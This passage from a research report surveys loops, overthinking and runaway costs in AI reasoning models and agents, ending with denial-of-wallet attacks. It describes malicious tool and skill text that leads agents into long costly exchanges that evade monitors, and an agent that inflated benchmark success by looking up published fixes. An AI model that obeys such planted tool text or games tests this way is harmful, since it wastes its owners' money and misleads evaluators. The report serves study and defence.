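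Loops also appeared in mazes where nothing was hard to learn. The training routes followed randomly chosen corridors, returning after each dead end for another random choice. The trained model gave some corridors slightly higher probabilities than others, and these differences persisted from one visit to the next. At temperature zero, it entered the most probable corridor about 12 times per maze and reached the goal in only 44% of mazes, compared with about 99% when some randomness was added. The second most probable corridor also tended to stay the same, even though the model never entered it, so the model wasn't simply copying its earlier moves.

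The mazes show that both mechanisms can cause loops, but not how common either is in practice. The evidence from real reasoning is more limited. On one AIME problem, the student kept restating how to form a two-letter word, but the teacher made progress when given everything the student had written up to that point. Results at temperature zero also overstate the problem, since most providers recommend a higher setting, partly to prevent loops.

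### Circular reasoning and attention

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 700 problems that tend to make models loop. The set has 100 problems of each of seven types, including square roots, long division, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. The paper distinguishes numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences.

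One small open model looped on 62% of these problems but on fewer than 7% of one year's AIME problems. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, looped on about 5%, and nearly all of those loops were numerical. With its reasoning turned off, Claude Opus 4.1 looped slightly more often, on 6.7%. The problems were chosen because they cause trouble, so none of these figures is a rate for normal use.

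Numerical loops can start from correct work. One third written to 500 decimal places is 500 threes in a row, and the model has to stop at the 500th.

Statement loops usually began when the model couldn't find a solution and, instead of giving up, wrote "But" or "Wait" and tried again. Duan and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity for each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups by how similar that activity was. The reasoning began to cycle through the same few groups while the wording was still changing, so circular reasoning can be an early stage of verbatim repetition.

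The researchers trace the loop's persistence to attention, the part of a model that weighs earlier text when it generates the next token. Most of the weight falls on the beginning of the text and on roughly the last 128 tokens. Just before a loop, words such as "Wait" receive an unusually large share of it. Once the most recent text is repetitive, the model works mainly from repetition, which makes further repetition likely.

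This fits well with the other experiments. A hard step can cause the impasse, and attention to recent text can then produce the rising probabilities that Xu and colleagues measured. But the evidence on attention is a correlation, based on comparing 50 looping responses with 50 that didn't loop. It comes mainly from two families of open models.

Duan and colleagues also built a detector that reads the model's internal activity and warns if signs of a statement loop persist over several sentences. In tests on eight models, it caught 64% to 76% of these loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the verbatim repetition began. It gave false alarms on 24% to 34% of the responses that didn't loop.

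Half of the test responses were loops, which makes the detector look more useful than it would be in practice. If 10 in 1,000 responses looped, the detector at its lowest false-alarm rate would catch about 7 of them and interrupt about 238 responses that were fine. Customers of closed models can't use it because they have no access to the model's internal activity.

### Reasoning past the answer

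*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) made unneeded reasoning a research topic. It describes an early reasoning model that gave 13 solutions to "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?", using 901 tokens. The first solution was correct and took 39 tokens. Later ones checked the sum by subtraction, in binary and in Roman numerals. On this question, reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as conventional ones.

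The pattern held on three sets of school mathematics problems. In more than 92% of the responses that contained the correct answer, the first solution already had it. The models also produced more solutions to easy problems than to hard ones, although hard problems took more tokens overall.

Continuing after the first correct answer can be reasonable, since the model has no confirmation that the answer is correct, and a later solution sometimes fixes an earlier mistake. In the same measurements, the extra tokens improved accuracy more on harder problems. On elementary-school problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview used 3.5 times as many tokens as a conventional mathematics model and scored 0.6 points higher (96.9% against 96.3%). On competition problems, it used about four times as many and scored 6.2 points higher (93.0% against 86.8%).

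*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Most models without a reasoning phase scored between 90% and 97% on its simple questions. On its hard questions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 32.1% with reasoning off, and GPT-4o scored 9.8%.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) estimated how accurate six models would be if they stopped at various points in their reasoning. The models scored 41% to 74% on its measure of redundant reasoning. Most late steps changed nothing, but final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its peak. This may overstate the drop, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually a bit too high. The best stopping point varied between attempts at the same question, so nobody could have set it in advance.

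### Agents that think instead of acting

An agent can often try something and see what happens instead of reasoning about it, an option it lacks in a mathematics test. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied about 3,900 runs in which agents tried to fix real software problems. They define overthinking as relying on predictions about what an action would do instead of taking it and looking at the result.

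The researchers saw overthinking take several forms. Some agents wrote ever more elaborate plans and carried out little of them. Others sent a whole chain of actions at once, assuming each would succeed, or stopped work because they had predicted the outcome. Of these, only endless planning can become a runaway process. An agent that stops too early fails the task but saves money.

A Claude model scored each run from 0 to 10 for these habits. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, and models with higher scores solved fewer problems. The paper's introduction describes the difference as "nearly three times", but the averages give a ratio of 1.6. It is also unclear whether these habits cause the failures, since an agent may speculate because it is stuck.

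Using more tokens didn't mean more overthinking in this sense. OpenAI's o1 scored 2.43 for overthinking when set to reason at length and 2.77, slightly worse, when set to reason briefly. The long setting solved 29.1% of the problems for $1,400, and the brief setting solved 21.0% for $400. Running the brief setting twice and keeping the run with the lower overthinking score solved 27.3% for $800, not counting the cost of the scoring model.

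### When more reasoning makes answers worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. One task is to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange and adds irrelevant statements about probability. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. In the transcripts, models consider the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant numbers.

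DeepSeek R1 did much worse, with its accuracy falling from 70% to 30% when the prompt contained five distractions. But the researchers got this result by collecting five responses to each question and ranking them by length, and a response may be long because the model had already gone wrong. When they instead told R1 to reason for longer, its accuracy didn't fall. Claude Opus 4 got worse under both methods, so its decline is better evidence that longer reasoning itself reduces accuracy.

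On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 became more accurate when told to reason more, but when it chose how long to reason, its longer responses were less accurate than its shorter ones. Gema and colleagues found no decline in accuracy on standard arithmetic tests.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews other work in which accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. One explanation is that errors accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake that the model never corrects, a chain of 100 steps avoids such mistakes only 37% of the time. The paper itself argues that the limit is how much text the model's attention can handle.

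Long wrong answers may also contain too little thought about any one idea. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that models often drop a promising approach too soon, with a word such as "alternatively", and that they switch approaches more often in wrong responses. Cutting such a response short would save tokens but wouldn't make the model finish its best idea.

*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests current models on 125 visual click-and-drag puzzles, such as moving a sofa around a corner. People solve these puzzles 94% of the time. The researchers examined 293 failed attempts by three open models that reason at length. In 68% of them, the mistake that decided the outcome appeared within the first two steps. The models questioned that mistake at some point in 89% of the failures but had abandoned it by the end in only 7.5%.

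In 58 failed attempts the reasoning reached a well-supported correct solution, and in 36 of those the model went back to its first idea. The longest attempts were the most likely to describe details that weren't on the screen. Ding and colleagues conclude that models reasoning at length justify a wrong belief instead of checking it. That is too strong as a general claim, because they looked only at failures, which leaves out any attempt in which the model corrected its mistake and solved the puzzle.

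### What effort settings buy

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let customers choose how much a model reasons, usually on a scale from low to high or maximum. Ding and colleagues ran four current models on their puzzles at every setting, and three of them did much better at higher settings. *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, compared low and high effort in ten models. Five did better at high effort, four did about the same, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved.

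| Model | Test | Lower effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Visual puzzles | 29.6% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Visual puzzles | 28.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Visual puzzles | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Operating a computer | 13.5% | 3.0% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash failed because its reasoning fell into repetitive loops that used up its steps. It hit the 20-step limit in 91.9% of its failed attempts. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash gained almost nothing from more effort on the visual puzzles, where its scores stayed between 29.6% and 33.6%.

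More reasoning effort often helps a given model, but the models that reason most aren't the best. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra used 319 reasoning tokens per puzzle attempt and solved 74% of the puzzles. Kimi K3, which has no medium setting and ran at high, used 24,015 and solved 32%. At Fable 5.2's output price, the reasoning for each attempt would cost about 1 cent for GPT-6 Astra and 96 cents for Kimi K3. GPT-6 Astra also used 2.3 times as much reasoning on the hardest quarter of the puzzles as on the easiest, while some weaker models used about the same amount on both.

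Sun and colleagues measured the cost of unnecessary effort. They ran eight models on mathematics, science and programming tasks at different effort settings and selected the tasks that a model solved at every setting. On these tasks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for a programming task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Much of the increase came from input, because the agent made 28.4 model calls on average instead of 14.7, and each call resent the growing history.

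Turning reasoning off can also be expensive, because an agent that doesn't think before each action may take many more of them. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, which made it 4.6 times as expensive.

Models sometimes failed tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. On 89 command-line tasks, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's effort by one setting led it to solve five tasks it had previously failed and fail eight it had previously solved. The researchers ran each agent task only once per setting, and their repeated runs on another test suggest that chance alone could produce about this many reversals. Some gains from higher effort were doubtful too. At its highest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the published fix in the project's history in 75% of programming tasks, compared with 15.9% at low effort. When the researchers removed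 the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if the result fails a check. On the command-line tasks, this raised Kimi K3's success from 73.0% to 84.3% and cut its cost by 30.5%. But for four of the eight models, the method cost more than always using the highest effort. Part of the improvement probably comes from the second attempt, which the runs at a fixed setting didn't get. The method also needs a reliable check, such as a set of tests, which many tasks don't have. The models were poor at choosing an effort level from a description of the task.

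### Budgets and length penalties

A token budget limits the cost of a response more firmly than an effort setting. With Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for instance, the software can stop the reasoning at a set length. This ends any loop inside the response, but it also cuts off useful reasoning that was about to reach an answer, and the customer still pays for the tokens already used.

Developers can also train a model to be brief. Chen and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview answer each training problem ten times, kept the correct responses, and trained it to prefer the shorter ones. They also removed redundant solutions from the examples. This cut the model's output on competition problems by 48.6% without lowering its accuracy. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a penalty for overthinking raised the best accuracy of a model that answers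 questions about sound from 76.5% to 77.1%. Its best responses used only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, so this is weak evidence about models that reason for thousands of tokens.

Such penalties are now a normal part of training. Sun and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4's developers trained specialist versions with different length penalties and then combined them, and that Kimi K3's developers penalised attempts that exceeded a problem's token budget. Kimi K3 still averaged 24,015 reasoning tokens on the visual puzzles, so a penalty during training doesn't guarantee short reasoning on unfamiliar tasks.

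The drawbacks of these penalties are harder to detect. A model that learns to stop early on easy problems may also stop early on hard ones, where extra reasoning helps most. Measuring this would require comparing two versions of a leading model that differ only in the penalty, and developers rarely publish such comparisons.

### The 37-hour Gemini call

The longest single call in this report may not be a case of overthinking. In *URGENT*, a post on Google's developer forum, Ryan_L reported a bill of several hundred dollars for the Gemini model. One call in the user's logs lasted 135,696 seconds (37 hours and 41 minutes), and the same thing had happened several times over a few days. According to the post, a call would occasionally produce an error and then continue in a loop.

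The model is unlikely to have written one continuous response for all that time. If its maximum context was a million tokens, it would have run out of room unless it wrote fewer than 7.4 tokens per second, and models usually write several times faster. At 50 tokens per second, it would have produced 6.8 million tokens in 37 hours.

The mention of an error suggests retries. Either the user's software or Google's servers may have sent the request again after each failure, while the log recorded everything as a single call. That would be a retry loop, as in the accounting agent's case, and the model could have behaved normally each time. Or the model may have fallen into repetition, reached its output limit, and started again because of a retry.

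A third possibility is that the connection stayed open. Providers charge for tokens, so a call that hung for 37 hours without generating anything should have cost very little. In that case the charge came from other calls or from a billing mistake. Another user in the thread complained of charges for Gemini 2.5 Pro and a video model they had never used, which suggests at least some of the disputed charges were not caused by loops.

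The post doesn't give the number of requests or the output tokens for each, which would settle whether the cause was repetition or retries. One request with an output near the model's limit would point to repetition, and hundreds of ordinary ones would point to retries. A Google employee apologised and referred the user to billing support. The user wrote that billing support seemed to think the user was responsible. The thread doesn't explain the cause or say whether Google refunded the money.

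## Why agents do not notice that they are looping

Most of the runaways described so far ended because a person saw the bill or a provider refused further requests, not because the agent recognised that it was stuck. But in a harness that runs until the model stops requesting tools, the model's judgment may be the only thing that can end a loop.

To end its loop unaided, the agent with the expired password has to notice that it is repeating its uploads, judge that they are getting it no closer to finishing, know roughly what they cost, and then stop. An agent can do one of these things and fail to do the next. In the OpenClaw experiments by Shapira and colleagues, Ash recognized that Flux was arguing with itself but did not intervene. Ash also left its two monitoring scripts running after warning that more of them would waste resources. The scripts are the better example because Ash had started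 them itself and could foresee the waste.

### How often agents repeat themselves

In the best-known count of such failures, Cemri, Pan and their team (2025) examined 1,642 records of multi-agent systems at work and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Step repetition, in which an agent redoes earlier steps without making progress, made up 15.7% of the failures. Missing the point at which to stop made up another 12.4%, twice the share for stopping too early (6.2%).

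The systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which are now old. The 14 kinds of failure also leave a lot out. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared them with failures that programmers had reported on GitHub, and 63% of the reported failures fit none of the 14 kinds.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the same 15.7% and 12.4% in a study of different agents. These figures almost certainly come from Cemri and Pan, since they match to the decimal, so they don't count as a second measurement. The paper's separate comparison of successful and failed runs is more informative. With Gemini-3-Flash, step repetition appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones.

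If half of all runs succeeded, a run with repetition would have a 55% chance of success, compared with 41% for a run without it. Repetition probably doesn't cause success, since longer runs have more chances to repeat a step and a careful agent runs the same tests after every edit. But at these rates, an agent that quit whenever it noticed repetition would abandon more runs that would have succeeded than runs that would have failed. The agent also has to judge whether the repetition is achieving anything.

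### Spotting a repeated step

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested whether a model can recognise something it has already seen. The model received 400 records, one per message, each containing a four-character code and two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to reply with a running count followed by "DOUBLON", French for duplicate. Otherwise, it had to reply with the count, the code and the sum of the numbers. Qwen3-8B, a small model, did the task 20 times with its reasoning turned off. The full history always fitted in its context.

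Before step 200, a run with no duplicate-recognition errors so far had a 0.19% chance of making one at each step. After step 200, the chance was 1.1%. Much of the difference came from distance:

| Steps since the code first appeared | Missed before step 200 | Missed after step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 40 | 7 of 120 | 4 of 100 |
| 150 | – | 20 of 80 |
| 300 | – | 8 of 80 |

The model also reported new codes as duplicates more often after step 200. It did this 39 times in 3,740 new codes, compared with once in 3,860 before.

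So even a small model usually spots an exact repeat from a few steps back, and larger models in the same family made fewer errors. They should therefore be able to notice a tight retry loop. But Serval's model was told to look for duplicates, and an agent trying to upload a file normally isn't. The agent also words each attempt differently, so it would have to recognise that two different commands do the same thing.

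Agents may lose count of their attempts when they have other text to process. Without irrelevant text, Serval's model kept a running count over 8,000 steps with no mistakes. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each message, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. In another test, Serval altered one count in the history by ten. The model still had the error about 20 steps later in every run, but a reminder of the true value before each message corrected it within two steps. An agent told to give up after ten attempts has to keep a similar count among pages of logs and error messages.

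### Every step looks reasonable alone

One explanation for loops is that a model chooses one action at a time. A single retry is usually sensible, so a model that evaluates each action separately could retry indefinitely without making a choice that looks wrong.

In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), the model Jev-1.13.0 chose correctly in all 200 isolated requests, each of which offered two to four tools and the option of using none. The paper contrasts this with the model's loops in multi-step tasks. *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Model has not Succeeded* (2024) gives an older and simpler example, in which agents moved around a grid. They always followed the rule that each move must be to a neighbouring square, but 77% of their failures came from going back and forth in one area.

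If choosing one step at a time causes loops, planning the whole task first should reduce them. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared the two approaches on question-answering tasks. Working step by step, Gemini-3-Flash repeated at least one call exactly in 30% to 45% of tasks. When it planned the whole task first, it did so in 1.9% of tasks on one set of questions and 5.9% on another. The gap widened when the search tool returned only its top result. On one set, the step-by-step agent then repeated calls in 66.9% of tasks.

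Planning made much less difference to the web-browsing agents in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026). About 21% of actions were repeats for the agent without a full plan, and 19% for the agent with one. But both agents' harnesses ended a run after more than three identical actions on an unchanged page, which limited how much either agent could repeat.

Even the large effect doesn't prove that planning helps an agent notice a loop. An agent that fixes its calls in advance has fewer chances to retry after a failure, so it would repeat less even if it noticed nothing. Some of Gemini-3-Flash's repeats were also unreasonable. The model often repeated a call with identical arguments immediately after learning that the call had failed or returned nothing, and a search that finds nothing will normally find nothing the second time.

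*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) suggests why a model might loop. Its agent had to open a mechanical puzzle by moving joints, and a failed attempt left the puzzle unchanged. The agent eventually broke out of its loops, but it often ran out of moves before solving the puzzle. The paper's interpretation is that the observation after a failed attempt contained nothing new to prompt a different action. But the agent's history normally grows with each failure, so a model that used the history would have a reason to try something else.

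### Earlier mistakes invite more

An agent's history may be part of the problem. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, fewer than half of the runs were still free of errors, even with Qwen3-32B, the best open model in the experiment.

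To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, so length alone was no longer much of a problem for them, but errors still made them less accurate.

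Sinha and colleagues' explanation is that training teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. By the same reasoning, forty failed install commands make a forty-first more likely, much as a repeated sentence makes another copy more likely within one response. The researchers also report the effect in more realistic agent tests, including one based on online shopping.

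The main objection to this explanation is that reasoning seems to prevent the problem. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Most leading models now reason before they act, so the explanation is probably weaker for them than it was for the models of 2024.

The researchers found that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to previous answers, which may be why bad ones did no harm. This works well for adding numbers, but a model that ignores its earlier answers may also overlook that it has tried something before. For models without reasoning, removing earlier turns from the context reduced the effect, while asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve it.

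### Forgotten attempts

An agent can't recognise a repeat if the earlier attempt is no longer in its context. Suppose the harness summarises the history every 100 steps, and each summary records that an upload is still failing but not which commands the agent has tried. Over 400 steps, the agent could run the same commands four times, treating them as new each time.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of agents that look for the causes of cloud failures, describes a similar problem in its guide for labelling agent failures: a model repeats its planning in consecutive replies and doesn't resume its earlier progress, "typically after truncation". This supports the explanation, but the guide only describes the problem and doesn't give its frequency.

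Lost history seems to be a minor cause. It accounted for only 2.8% of the failures that Cemri and Pan recorded, far less than step repetition. Serval's model also missed duplicates when it had the entire history. But long runs with automatic compaction have become normal since Cemri and Pan collected their data, so the share may be higher today.

Shortening the history can hurt by erasing the record of what failed, but it can also help by removing mistakes that the model might otherwise imitate. A harness could try to keep the record and still remove the mistakes by replacing the failed attempts with a short list of them.

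In a related test, Serval listed all the codes seen so far before each message and left the history in place. The chance of a first duplicate-recognition error fell from 0.39% to 0.19% per step, but the running count then failed in every run. Repeating the task's rules before each message was worse, with the model making a duplicate-recognition error within the first 25 steps in all eight runs. Both additions were relevant to the task, so a programmer can't assume that a reminder that looks helpful is harmless.

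### No clock and no bill

A model learns about time and money only from text. Two steps look the same whether three seconds or three hours passed between them, unless the harness or a tool reports the time. The model also normally has no running total of its spending, though it could in principle estimate one from the length of its history.

Bai and colleagues asked eight models to predict how many tokens they would need to fix a software problem. The agents could look through the project and run preliminary commands, but had to give an estimate instead of attempting the fix. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, so the predictions accounted for no more than about 15% of the variation. All eight models guessed too low. The error was worst for input tokens, where predictions stayed small even when actual use ran into the millions.

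Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also used more than twice as many tokens on predicting as on the task itself. GPT-5.2's predictions used less than 6% as many tokens as the task and were about as good as most other models'.

Estimating an agent's usage before the work begins is hard for anyone, since two runs of the same task can differ so much. An estimate made partway through should be easier. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models and then replayed them. At each step, they showed the model its history and a summary of what it had used so far, and asked it either to give a range for how much more it would use or to say that success had become impossible. The four tasks were solving a box-pushing puzzle, answering questions with a search tool, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse.

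In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Weaker models gave more optimistic estimates. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Missing information about spending therefore can't be the whole explanation, because these models had a summary of their usage and were still too optimistic. A record of what an agent has spent doesn't show whether its next attempt will work.

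Asking the question was still useful. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each run the first time the model answered "impossible".

| Model | Failed runs ended early | Tokens saved on failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 55.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28.2% |

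The rule would have lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because models sometimes answered "impossible" in runs that went on to succeed. Nobody asked the agents this question in the original runs, so a correct judgment they could have made had no effect. But in 42% to 63% of the failed runs, the model never answered "impossible".

Training can improve this judgment. A small Qwen model's predictions of whether a box-pushing run would succeed were right only 25.5% of the time before training and about 90% of the time after training on examples. Estimating the remaining cost was harder. After further training, the model's ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time. The skill also transferred poorly, with models keeping just 17% to 36% of their score on a different task.

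A separate program can do the forecasting instead, as *TokenCast* does without extra model calls. In a replay of recorded runs, stopping rules based on its forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens on average than a fixed budget that let the same share of runs finish.

### Rewards for finishing

A model may also continue because its training favoured persistence. Developers often train agents on tasks with an automatic check and reward the attempts that pass. If an unsolved task scores zero however much the agent spent on it, the agent loses no reward by trying again and might still pass.

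An owner has to weigh the cost as well. Let p be the chance that the next attempt succeeds, V the value of success and c the cost of the attempt. Leaving aside what later attempts might achieve, the next one is worth making only if

**p·V > c**

If fixing a bug is worth $20 and the next attempt costs $1.66, like the hundredth step of the run priced earlier, the attempt is worth making only if p, its chance of success, is above 8.3%. If the training reward leaves out the cost c, the attempt is worth making under that reward whenever p is above zero.

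Instructions can also keep an agent looping. An agent told to continue until every test passes has no instructions for what to do when a test can't pass. Codex's goal mode even restarts an agent that stops before meeting its goal.

Bai and colleagues' data are consistent with this explanation. All eight models solved the same 230 of the 500 software problems, and all eight failed on another 100. The models generally used more tokens on the problems that none of them solved than on those they all solved, whereas an agent that recognised a hopeless problem early would use few. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million extra tokens on each unsolved problem, and Kimi-K2 used about two million, which would cost $16 at Fable 5.2's full input price. Across the models, the more expensive runs of a given problem contained more repeated views and edits of the same files, and were little or no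 more accurate than runs of moderate cost.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a model it calls Model E kept returning to a plan that had already failed, while another, Model F, tended to give up. Such differences suggest that persistence depends on how developers train a model.

None of this shows that the reward is responsible. Models differ in many other ways, and unsolved problems may require more reading. A proper test, which these studies didn't run, would train two versions of one model, penalise only one for tokens spent on failed tasks, and compare how soon each gave up.

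Some evidence also suggests that agents are not generally reluctant to stop. Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how readily their agents asked people for detailed instructions, even after being told to act autonomously. Faults in OpenClaw's scheduling may have caused some of this, but the agents kept asking after an upgrade partly fixed the problem.

### Deciding to stop

An agent can correctly decide to stop and still fail to do so. In an example from *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, an agent wrote "I am giving up" on turn 71 and then restated that intention on the next turn.

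Ash had a similar difficulty when a researcher pressed it for more and more concessions over a breach of privacy. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied whenever someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that it had no way to filter messages or halt its own processing. Better judgment wouldn't have helped. The harness has to give the model an action that ends the run or mutes a conversation, and must carry out that action when the model uses it.

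Agents do sometimes stop sensibly. Ash ended its three-minute file check once nothing had changed, as the request had specified. The request that led to its nine-day exchange with Flux had no stopping condition. These are single trials with one model, so they can't establish a rule, but an agent given a stopping condition at least has something to check.

The harness can also detect some loops. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026), for instance, the harness sends the agent a message when it takes exactly the same action twice in a row.

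Newer models are better at some of the underlying skills. Each Claude Sonnet generation that Bai and colleagues tested predicted its own token use better than the one before. Sinha and colleagues measured how many lookups and additions a model could carry out in one response with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

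Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's best can probably go much further, but they may not be equally good at recognising a hopeless run. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most software problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at telling which runs would fail. Across the models and tasks, the correlation between solving problems and estimating budgets was only about 0.35.

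## Loops caused on purpose to run up a bill

An agent that doesn't detect its own loops is an easy target for someone who wants to cause one. Security researchers use the term "denial of wallet" for an attack that aims to run up the victim's bill instead of taking a service offline.

An ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a website with requests until it has no capacity left for real visitors. Many cloud services don't run out of capacity this way, because the provider adds machines as demand rises and charges the owner for them. The service keeps working during the flood, but its owner gets a large bill.

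Denial of wallet also differs from the theft of account keys. The thieves who cost a three-person agency $14,000 in a day had its keys and made the calls to Claude themselves. In a denial of wallet, the attacker has no access to the account and the victim's own software makes the paid calls, so changing the keys, which would end a theft, doesn't stop the attack.

### Origins in serverless computing

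*Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) was the first academic analysis of attacks meant to run up a bill. It covers serverless computing, in which a cloud provider runs a programmer's code whenever something triggers it, such as a visitor's request. The provider charges for the running time, so an attacker can raise the bill by triggering the code more often or by making each run take longer. Kelly and colleagues also described a slow version, "leeching", in which a program keeps triggering the code at a rate low enough to pass for real traffic. They knew of no recorded attack at the time.

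Denial of wallet was once considered unique to serverless computing, but the term has since spread. *Detection of Compromised Functions in a Serverless Cloud Environment* (2024) applies it to cloud applications in general and treats the budget as the resource the attacker exhausts. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) covers it alongside the related term "economic denial of sustainability".

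One of the earliest uses of the phrase "denial of wallet" was in a report by OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of software security risks. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* now puts denial of wallet in a wider category that covers any application that lets users make excessive and uncontrolled use of a language model. It also includes overloading a service and copying a model by collecting its answers. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* says the category grew out of an older entry on denial of service.

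SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth on the 2025 list to sixth on the 2026 list. OWASP (2026) says the new list draws on thousands of real incidents, but its announcement gives no number for denial of wallet.

OWASP's 2025 text describes an attacker who sends a high volume of requests. An attack on an agent may need only one request, because the agent makes the remaining calls itself. A limit on requests per user wouldn't catch this, but OWASP also recommends timeouts and a cap on total actions.

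### A correct answer with 658 times the output

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, studied an attacker who controls one of the tools an agent uses. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for describing tools and exchanging results. The attacker words the tool's text so that the agent completes several extra rounds, writing a lot in each, as if the result required them. The tool then returns the correct result. The attacker doesn't change the user's request, the model or the harness.

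The researchers tested six models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, on 464 requests from two collections, ToolBench and BFCL. Each request needed one tool. On BFCL, Mistral Large normally wrote 87 tokens per request, but under attack it wrote 57,255, 658 times as many.

The paper presents this as an increase in cost per query, but it measured only output tokens. The multiple is so high because the normal output was so short. Of the 12 combinations of model and collection, this one produced the fewest tokens under attack. Seed-32B wrote 85,037 tokens on ToolBench, about 66 times its normal output, and that was the smallest multiple in the study.

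At Fable 5.2's price, 57,255 output tokens cost $2.29. The attack multiplies the total cost by much less once input is included, because even an easy request includes the cost of sending the agent's instructions. Suppose the context starts at 10,000 tokens and a normal request takes two model calls. If the attack raises this to seven calls and spreads the output evenly over six of them, the total cost without caching rises about 27-fold, from 16 cents to $4.45.

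Earlier attacks made a model write too much within one response, so the maximum output length limited the damage. That maximum was 16,384 tokens in these tests, and the attack exceeded it by spreading the text over several responses.

Depending on the model and collection, 76% to 96% of the attacked requests ended with both the long exchange and a correct answer. For Llama 3.3 70B on ToolBench, 96.2% did, and the model solved 98.1% of the requests without the attack. A user who checked only the answers would notice little except the delay.

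Monitoring software did no better. Zhou and colleagues asked the models to judge their own behaviour, and ran two safety models on the full record of each run. Each method flagged under 3% of the attacks. Safety models detect harmful content, and a long, polite exchange with a tool contains none. Filters that measure how improbable a text is also failed, because the malicious tool's text was no more improbable than that of genuine tools. Such filters can easily catch some older attacks that used gibberish, according to *ReasoningBomb* (2026).

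An owner can detect the attack from the token count if they know how many tokens the request normally uses. This is easy to know for a lookup that takes 87 tokens, but not for a long task. Bai and colleagues found that token use differed by up to thirtyfold between ordinary runs of the same task, so an owner could mistake even a 27-fold rise for normal variation.

### Smaller increases on working systems

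The 658-fold increase comes from a simulator with fixed tool results. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of attack on a working installation of OpenClaw, hiding it in a skill (an installable set of instructions for an agent). The table shows the cost of one request at list prices, before any discount for caching.

| Model | Normal request | Heaviest attack | Increase |
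|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 14.8 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.4 times |

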